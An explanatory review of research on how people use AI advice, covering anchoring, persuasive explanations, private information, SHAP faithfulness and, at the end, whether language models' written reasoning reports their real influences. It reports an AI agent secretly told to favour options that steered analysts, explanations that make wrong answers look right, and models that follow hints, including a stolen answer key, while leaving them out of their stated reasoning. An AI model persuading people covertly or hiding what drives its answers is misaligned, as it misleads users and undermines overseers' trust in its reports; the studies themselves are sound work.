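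Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a regression, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on an expert's second estimate as the expert's first one did, and it had more influence under time pressure. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one.

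Rosbach and colleagues treat any systematic shift towards the AI as anchoring. But the experts became more accurate overall with the AI, so at least part of the shift was justified. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without the AI, and experts who look at an image again after two weeks will give somewhat different answers. Because those new answers and the AI's both tend towards the truth, the regression would give the AI's answers some weight even if the experts had ignored them.

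### Summaries before and after the reviews

A cleaner test gives everyone the same information in different orders. An ideal reasoner would reach the same judgment either way, so a difference in people's final judgments must come from the order.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with 278 people and four Amazon products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of every summary and chose positive and negative sets of reviews, so the two sources sometimes conflicted.

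A summary shifted people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar effect whether they came first or second. Among summaries shown first, negative ones shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points and positive ones by 0.3. The product description may already have made a good impression, leaving less room for positive summaries to improve it. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

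Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source people saw anchored their judgment. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because the figures measure how much attitudes changed when each source appeared, and someone who has just read four reviews has less to learn from a summary of reviews. When the sources conflicted, the researchers' main model implies that a summary shown first moved attitudes by about 0.8 points and the reviews then moved them back by about 1.5, so final ratings leaned toward the reviews. The model can't show whether ratings leaned less toward the reviews when the summary came first, because it assumes that order changes the effect of both sources equally.

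So people who go on to read the evidence seem able to recover from a misleading summary. The greater risk is that people read only the summary. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed.

### When an answer replaces the search for evidence

An AI's answer can also remove the doubt that would have made someone look further. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which people could answer or decline questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI declined 6%.

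Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments, but only because the researchers had picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative about anchoring, but people had no film to check, so it does not show that they ignored evidence.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* measures the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. The study's 27 participants solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points but left confidence almost unchanged (3.66 before and 3.61 after, on a five-point scale). Seeing the explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

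So participants seem to have read the explanation as support for a choice they had already made. The design made this likely, because everyone answered twice before seeing the explanation. They might have used it differently if they had seen it before answering.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of problems, from questions about long texts to spotting deception. They selected the questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

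Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but if people had simply anchored on wrong answers, they should have done worse than people without help, and they didn't. A better sign of anchoring is that participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. This comes from a qualitative analysis, so the strength of the tendency is unknown.

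The researchers also tried splitting each question into about nine subtasks. People worked on the subtasks where the AI was unsure, and the AI combined the results. People's gains then did not depend in the same way on whether the AI was right. Hiding the AI's answers would naturally explain this, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were hidden. Its methods section says participants saw the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks, but its results section says they did not.

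Splitting the work raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy at detecting deception did not change, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never asked people whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

### Persuasive written explanations

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models asked to explain a wrong answer often made it look right by reframing the question or presenting selected details. Someone who already has that answer in mind may accept such an explanation especially easily.

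*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real proposals for a global health competition should go on to the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

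Screeners who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The rationale made no difference when a recommendation concerned an objective criterion. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. This may be because screeners can check a factual claim against the proposal but have no similar way to check an opinion about its quality.

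Mouse movements are a rough sign of who was checking. In the 2024 version of the paper, screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to reject a proposal on objective grounds overrode it more often, particularly when it came with a rationale. When the grounds were subjective, screeners who engaged more agreed more often. These are correlations, and screeners who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to confirm their doubts.

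Later versions of the research compare the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version, recommendations alone improved screeners' decisions, but recommendations with written rationales did not. Rationales led screeners to reject more of the proposals the experts wanted to advance. The researchers say this happened because the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

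The results differ somewhat between versions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI did better than people alone. In both versions, written rationales made people follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions more than a bare recommendation did. Both sets of results depend on the experts' opinions, since nobody knows which rejected proposals would have succeeded.

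A laboratory experiment with known outcomes had a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. Three-quarters then watched an explanation appear word by word, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, before they could answer.

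Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. Because the AI was right about 70% of the time, following it five percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right, would raise accuracy by only two points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The most persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but that finding is exploratory.

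Longer explanations may sway people more. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang (2026) had 124 people judge the political leaning of news articles with an AI's help. Detailed explanations were associated with about three times the odds of switching answers, compared with brief ones. Prior knowledge may make people harder to sway. According to DHInsights, trained clinicians were much harder to persuade than laypeople when a plausible explanation of a skin condition conflicted with their own judgment.

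Written explanations can also help people catch mistakes. In a separate experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
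| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the LSAT questions, only the people who saw the AI's own explanation did better than the AI. Readers can check the steps of an argument about a logic question against the question itself, so a bad argument may expose a wrong answer. On the visual puzzles, people who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, although the differences between groups were not reliable. Each group in both experiments had only 20 people. The LSAT result still suggests that seeing the answer first does less harm when people can easily test the reasons given for it.

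### Answering before the AI does

A simple remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to examine the signals at least once, and the explanation can focus on where their answer differs from the AI's. This makes the approach well suited to learning, and explanations did improve learning in the Street View experiment, where people guessed the city first.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer takes more time, because they have to do the whole task themselves. They may also stick too closely to their first answer. In the three-stage puzzle experiment, each additional point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice more the further it is from their first judgment. If the AI is right, people have the most to learn from the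 advice that is furthest from their own judgment.

Committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect people from persuasion either. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 experienced analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. Among those who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

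The researchers assigned the agent's preferences at random, so its influence can't be due to one option being better than the other. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments in their answers, but only 15% credited the AI. An explanation can therefore teach people reasons that they go on to use, even when the side it supports was chosen at random.

### Delaying or withholding the answer

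Designers can also give people more time with the case. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. Similarly, the pathologists relied on the AI more under time pressure. But extra time helps people learn a signal only if they also know where to look.

Withholding the answer altogether on some cases gives people practice and shows whether they can manage without the AI. Without such tests, a loss of skill can go unnoticed. MIT News reports on a study in which people used an AI to help them spot false news. By the fourth week, their unaided performance on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, yet about a quarter of them felt they were improving. A decline isn't inevitable, since the novices who learned to read CT scans with an AI got better at reading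 them unaided.

Withholding the AI's answer deprives people of its help on those cases. In another of the visual puzzle experiments, people got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. A hospital could avoid this loss by having doctors practise on past cases with known outcomes.

### Prompts that force reflection

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept the AI's answer, using what researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. The idea comes from fields like medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes people reconsider a quick judgment. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the stricter designs improved decisions but were less usable,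 and warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and worsen performance.

Later tests have had similar results. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve how appropriately people relied on a language model. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

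These results show how people use the AI's advice, but not whether anyone learned a signal. The wording of the prompt probably affects whether people learn one. Asking "Why might the AI be wrong?" keeps their attention on the AI's answer, while asking "What in this video suggests a fake, and what suggests it is genuine?" directs it back to the evidence.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

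If people see the AI's evidence but not its answer, they have to reach a conclusion themselves. The MIT Media Lab mentions research in which systems that asked questions supported people's reasoning better than systems that gave answers. In deepfake detection, a system might ask whether the face flickers and let the viewer decide whether the video is fake.

Hiding the AI's answer is hard because many explanations reveal it. Suppose an agent sees only the average price of 225 and the SHAP values for the flat with a balcony, +20 and +15. The agent can add these up to get the AI's price of 260. Lai and colleagues' red and green highlights also revealed the answer, and highlights without the colours gave no reliable benefit.

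Stating the general rule may be a better compromise. An estate agent who knows that each square metre adds 2 to the AI's price and a balcony adds 30 can still work out that price, but she has to check the flat's area and whether it has a balcony.

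## What if the person knows something the AI does not?

An estate agent who knows the AI's pricing rule can check it against the flat she is pricing. She may also know something the rule leaves out, such as a plan to build a main road outside. This is *private information*, which is relevant to the decision but which the AI doesn't have. If she prices every flat exactly as the AI does, her prices add nothing to the AI's. So besides using evidence as the AI does, people need to combine its prediction sensibly with what only they know.

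### Averaging and adjusting

Suppose an algorithm uses public data to forecast demand of 120 units for a product. The manager knows that a customer who used to buy 30 units has left, which the algorithm's data doesn't include, so the right forecast is 90. Her own forecast is 80, because she estimates 110 from the public data and then subtracts 30. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's, she gets 100.

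The average halves her error from misreading the public data, from 10 to 5. But it also halves her adjustment for the lost customer, from 30 to 15, although all 30 units are gone. She should have started from the algorithm's 120 and subtracted 30. The table also includes a product for which she misreads the public data in the same way but has no private information.

| | Customer lost | No private information |
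|---|---|---|
| Right forecast | 90 | 120 |
| Algorithm | 120 | 120 |
| Manager alone | 80 | 110 |
| Average of the two | 100 | 115 |
| Algorithm, adjusted for private information | 90 | 120 |

No fixed weighting is right for both products, because the manager would have to give her own forecast a weight of 75% for the first and 0% for the second. The formula for how far people should move towards an AI's answer gives the best single weight over many cases, but a manager who can tell when she has private information can do better than any fixed weight.

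Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice weighting. People who average this way follow the algorithm too closely when they know something valuable and not closely enough when they don't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after being given access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average as the researchers had expected, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

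### Telling people what the algorithm knows

In their next experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which signals the algorithm used, but not how much each signal counted or in which direction. Prediction error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to stop participants from averaging at all and had them depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information. This cut error by 34%. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to which method works better.

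A list of the algorithm's inputs is useful because the manager has to know whether the forecast of 120 already allows for the lost customer. If the algorithm had a record of the cancellation, the right forecast would be 120, and subtracting 30 would count the loss twice. She can work this out without knowing how much weight the algorithm gives to the season or the price.

Feature attributions also name the signals behind a prediction. If people with private information do better after seeing SHAP values, the names may have helped them more than the numbers. An experiment could separate the two by showing one group the names alone. (The names could not have helped in Bauer and colleagues' investment game, where everyone already knew which facts the AI used.)

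The list can mislead when something only the person knows about has already affected the data. Suppose the departing customer had cut last month's order by 10, and the algorithm carried that drop into its forecast. The forecast of 120 would then include a third of the loss, so the manager should subtract only 20. An explanation showing that recent sales had lowered the forecast by 10 could help her, provided she realised that the drop came from that customer.

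Firms can also ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes. The manager answers "minus 30", and the computer subtracts 30 from its forecast. If she instead gives her own forecast of 80, the firm can't tell whether she lost a customer worth 40, or lost one worth 30 and misread the public data by 10.

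If she misread the data in the same way every time, software could learn the habit and correct for it. The researchers prove that the two questions work equally well for perfectly consistent forecasters. But people are inconsistent, as the lens model studies found. The more erratically they read public data, the greater the advantage of asking only about private information. The advantage shrinks if they also judge the private information erratically. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

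People's own knowledge can be quite valuable in practice. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) ran a large field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops. Letting people adjust the forecasts that fed the inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, large suppliers or little sales history, and an algorithm has less data to work with when the sales history is short.

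The same introduction describes a field experiment by a different Wang and colleagues (2025) on loan applications. They varied how much information the evaluators needed and whether the algorithm disclosed its reasons. In all four versions, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, and the gain was largest when people noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and overruled it.

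A person may also recognize that a case is unlike anything in the AI's training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that people adjust AI predictions by amounts that are too similar in ordinary and unusual cases. Participants who faced a mixture of the two were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who faced only one kind. A warning beside unusual cases reduced this distance by 35%, an endorsement beside ordinary ones reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. Such a warning might have helped the property experts who applied in Chemnitz the weight they had given Green voters in Frankfurt.

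### Counting shared evidence twice

The manager can subtract the full 30 because the algorithm's data included nothing about the loss of the customer. More often, a person's view and an AI's prediction are partly based on the same evidence. Treating them as independent is a mistake called *correlation neglect*.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If they use separate evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, and the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor does, the AI's flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will wrongly put the chance at 83.1%.

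The paper's model measures overlap as the share of the AI's signals that the person already has. All signals are equally informative, and the person and the AI each average the ones they have. A person who neglects the overlap then combines the two estimates as if they had no signal in common. The average squared error is

error = 1/T + (2 × s × a)/T²

where s is the share of overlap and a is the precision of the AI's estimate. T adds up the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, of the person's estimate and of the AI's. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number is better.) The first term is the error if nothing overlapped, and the second is the price of the overlap.

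Suppose everyone starts with knowledge worth 12 signals, the person has 12 more, and those 12 include two-thirds of the AI's signals. The table gives the average squared errors for AIs of three strengths. Someone with only the starting knowledge would have an error of 1.

| AI's signals | Shared with the person | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Ideal reasoner with both estimates |
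|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

An ideal reasoner would use the AI with six signals to reduce the error by 0.017, which is the AI's complementary information value in this setting. But the person's mistake adds 0.024 to the error, so the AI does more harm than good. When the AI has 12 signals, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. With 15, the AI does best by itself, although the person still has two signals that it lacks.

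In this model, an AI always helps a person who has fewer than half of its signals. If the person has more than half, the AI helps only if it is strong enough, which in the example means having more than eight signals. In the example, if the overlap is above three-quarters, the pair never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however strong the AI is.

The researchers conclude that if AIs improve and people don't get better at using them, an AI will eventually do better alone than paired with a person. This assumes the AI can keep finding new signals. If only a quarter of its signals overlapped with the person's, it would need about 31 signals to do better alone. It might run out of new ones long before that, because much of what people notice never gets into the data.

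The formula also implies that teaching people an AI's decision rule can fail to help them if they keep using the AI. Suppose the person in the middle row learns to use the AI's other four signals as well. Her error when she works alone falls from 0.500 to 0.429. But she now uses every signal behind the AI's prediction herself. If she still treats that prediction as independent, her error is 0.480, almost the same as it was with the AI before the lesson. She benefits from the lesson only if she works without the AI or knows to stop adding its prediction to her own view.

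An explanation could help by showing people which of the AI's evidence they have already counted. If a radiologist sees that the AI's heatmap covers a shadow she had already noticed, she should treat its flag mostly as a repeat of what she knew. The explanation experiments described so far didn't test whether people make this correction.

### How radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own

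Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz looked for these mistakes among radiologists. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gained much less from an AI's predictions than ideal reasoners would have. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two.

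*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports estimated weights from that experiment of 0.26 for the AI's prediction and 0.87 for the radiologist's own reading. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, and someone who correctly combined two independent sources would give each a weight of 1. Suppose the chance of a disease is 50% beforehand, the radiologist's reading suggests 70% and the AI's prediction is 90%. The estimated weights give 79%. The right answer would be 95% if the sources were independent, and 90% if the AI's prediction already contained everything the radiologist saw, so 79% is too low in both cases.

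Double counting causes less error in an example like this because the AI gets so little weight. If both sources point to 90% and the AI has only repeated the radiologist's evidence, the same weights give 92% instead of the correct 90%.

The radiology team then worked out the best way to divide the cases. Their solution gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely has a radiologist see the AI's prediction. It applies only if nobody can correct the radiologists' mistakes. A good explanation might correct them, but it would have to correct enough of them to work better than dividing the cases.

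### Showing less of the prediction

Another approach is to give people something simpler than a precise probability, on the assumption that they will misuse the probability. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's risk score as a probability, and some learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

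Specialists who learned whether the AI's probability was above 50% made 4 percentage points more correct decisions than those who saw the exact probability, and 6 points more than those who worked alone. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact probability. When participants could choose what to see, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the exact probability.

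People can make better decisions when they are told less about the AI's prediction. Suppose a specialist distrusts the AI and approves a loan only if the predicted chance of repayment is at least 60%. She will wrongly turn down applicants at 55%. If she hears only that an applicant is above 50%, she can't tell the 55% cases from the 90% cases. A typical applicant in that group is a good risk, so she approves them all. What she hears is true, and this works without anyone finding out why she distrusts the AI.

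Once the AI's score was known, these specialists' own views of an application did not help to predict repayment, so the best thing they could do was follow the AI. A specialist who knows something the AI does not can make better decisions if she sees the score itself, rather than only "above 50%". Suppose she learns that an applicant has just lost a job, and that this halves the odds of repayment. If the score was 55%, the chance of repayment falls to 38% and she should deny the loan, but if it was 90%, the chance falls only to 82% and she should approve it. The yes-or-no signal shows both scores as "above 50%", so she can't tell which decision is right.

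### Leaving confident predictions to the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied people who did have information the AI lacked. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, earned a bonus for each correct answer and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, statements given a 70% chance of being true were true 70% of the time.

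In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But when the AI's probability was 50%, so following it was no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

The second stage tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. In one, the AI decided when it was confident and left the other statements to people. The table shows the share of all statements classified correctly, including those the AI decided by itself.

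| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

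Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people its probability every time. Showing people the probability for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also calculated that a classifier combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities as well as possible would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than dividing the statements between people and the AI.

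The fact-checkers did no better with the three-level signal than with the exact probability, while the loan specialists gained 4 points from their yes-or-no signal. The fact-checkers' own information probably explains some of the difference, because it made the details of the AI's prediction more useful to them.

The fact-checkers underused the AI for a different reason than the radiologists did. In the same kind of model, they gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their use of the AI's probability would have raised it by only 0.1. Explaining how the AI reached its prediction would therefore have addressed the smaller problem, and feedback on their own mistakes might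 have helped them more.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. But overall, this had little effect on the quality of the information they gathered.

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. People who saw its probability for every statement would be right on 83.0%, less often than Sol alone. The best arrangement would leave 13.9% of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

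Much of what the fact-checkers contributed may have been information that GPT-4o couldn't look up. A manager who has spoken to a departing customer has a longer-lasting advantage, because the AI can't learn about that conversation by searching the web.

### How these methods compare with explanations

None of these experiments compared its method directly with an explanation of the AI's rule, so the comparison has to be made across different tasks. While the AI is available, these methods have worked better than explanations. Neither SHAP values in the house-price experiment nor Bansal and colleagues' explanations reliably improved accuracy. By contrast, listing the algorithm's inputs cut error by a quarter, and selective automation came close to the best result that any combination of people and AI could have achieved.

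Some of this advantage comes from the choice of task. Balakrishnan and colleagues were studying private information, so their task let participants benefit from knowing something the algorithm did not. Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants had no such information, so a signal that made the AI easier to follow could only help them. A hospital or bank would first have to find out whether its staff know things the AI does not.

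People who want to learn from the AI would learn much less from the alternatives. A yes-or-no signal reveals even less about how the AI uses evidence than a probability does. Selective automation removes the clear cases, from which a beginner could most easily learn what a signal means, and leaves cases where people can learn little from the AI. If the AI then became unavailable, people would have to decide many cases of the kind they had stopped seeing. SHAP values, by contrast, moved the property experts' beliefs towards the AI's weights.

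People can't learn those weights from a list of inputs either, but they can learn what information the AI lacks and use that in every later case with the same AI. Explanations could help in a similar way with evidence that the person and the AI share. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that when the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the AI's probability is no longer enough, because the best decision also depends on what that probability is based on. They found little research on how the form of an explanation relates to this overlap.

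## Does the explanation report what the AI really uses, and should people copy it?

Evidence can overlap inside an AI as well as between an AI and a person. When two of an AI's signals carry the same information, feature attribution methods must split the credit between them, and different methods split it differently. The resulting explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not correctly report what the AI's prediction depended on. Even a faithful explanation can teach people something they shouldn't use, because the AI's rule may be wrong or may rely on something like a job applicant's sex.

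### When two signals share the credit

Suppose the pricing AI's data include each flat's area twice, in square metres and in square feet, but its rule uses only the square metres. Two ways of computing SHAP values then give different values for the flat of 90 square metres with a balcony.

| Method | Square metres | Square feet | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over real flats that match the known values | +10 | +10 | +15 |
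| Change each signal separately | +20 | 0 | +15 |

The first method gives each area figure 10, because learning either one raises the expected price by 20 and learning the other then adds nothing. The second method gives the square feet zero, because changing them never changes the price.

Only the second row shows which measurements the rule uses. An AI that used square feet and ignored square metres would produce the same prices, and the first method would give both AIs the same numbers. But the second method needs prices for flats that can't exist, such as one that measures both 90 square metres and 700 square feet. A complex model that wasn't trained on such flats may give them meaningless prices, which then affect the explanation. SHAP's formal definition follows the first method, but common software often uses the second as a shortcut.

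Splitting the credit can also hide a signal. In *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) point out that a protected attribute, such as age, may rank lower when the model also includes features that depend on it. If age, years of experience and year of graduation share the credit, each may look minor, and a screen that lists only the top few signals may show none of them.

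### A more basic objection to SHAP

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that, even when signals are independent, SHAP values for some classifiers assign more importance to irrelevant signals than to relevant ones. A signal is irrelevant in this sense if it belongs to no minimal set of signals that guarantees the prediction.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example that works equally well with the prices of flats. Suppose an AI prices four equally common kinds of flat as follows.

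| | Balcony | No balcony |
|---|---|---|
| Renovated | 260 | 260 |
| Not renovated | 270 | 230 |

For a renovated flat with a balcony, the renovation alone determines the price, 260. Yet SHAP assigns 0 to the renovation and +5 to the balcony. The average price is 255, so learning about the renovation first raises the expected price by 5. Learning about the renovation after the balcony lowers the expected price by 5, from 265 to 260, so the two effects cancel out. In another example, with three signals, SHAP assigns 0 to the only relevant signal and −0.5 to an irrelevant one.

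One defense of SHAP is that it is meant only to divide up the difference between this price and the average, and the renovation's effect on that difference does average out to zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) responds to several possible challenges and adds examples from tables, decision trees and decision diagrams. The defense is mathematically sound, but people who see a SHAP value of 0 will usually conclude that the signal didn't matter.

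Létoffé and colleagues blame the quantity that SHAP divides up, which is the expected prediction. They keep Shapley's averaging formula but propose applying it to a quantity based on whether the known signals guarantee the prediction. In the example, the renovation would then get all the credit.

That would describe this flat better, but nobody would learn the rule from it. An agent who concluded that balconies don't matter would be wrong about unrenovated flats, where a balcony adds 40. The counterexamples also show that SHAP can mislead in this way, but they don't show how often it does so with models in everyday use. If a rule is a weighted sum of independent signals, SHAP never gives credit to a signal that isn't used in the rule.

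### Simple summaries of complex rules

Stating the rule avoids these problems if the rule is short. If it isn't, people get a summary, which can be wrong about every case. For example, the weighted sum that best fits the four prices above adds 10 for a renovation and 20 for a balcony, and it misprices each kind of flat by 10.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied a regulator who can see only a simple summary of a lender's complex credit score. They built a complex score from more than 500 features, using data on over 200,000 borrowers, and calculated how different kinds of oversight would affect lending. Without oversight, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants.

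A summary based on the variables that best described the score overall let the regulator reduce this gap to 0.9 points. One based on the variables most closely related to differences between the groups reduced it to almost zero. Making the lender use a model simple enough to read in full reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the score much worse at predicting repayment.

The best summary therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator's summary should cover the part of the rule that might treat groups differently, while a summary for someone learning from the AI should cover the part that person gets wrong, which is the idea behind ILIV-SHAP. But Blattner and colleagues studied regulation and did not test whether people learn more from targeted summaries.

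### Do language models give their real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The models acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a Stanford professor's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer they had supposedly given earlier in 35.5%.

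These rates depend heavily on the test. An earlier experiment found a rate of 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint, but final answers are also shorter and leave out much of the reasoning.

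How often a model's reasoning reports an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models stated this less often when the signs came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when they came in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out.

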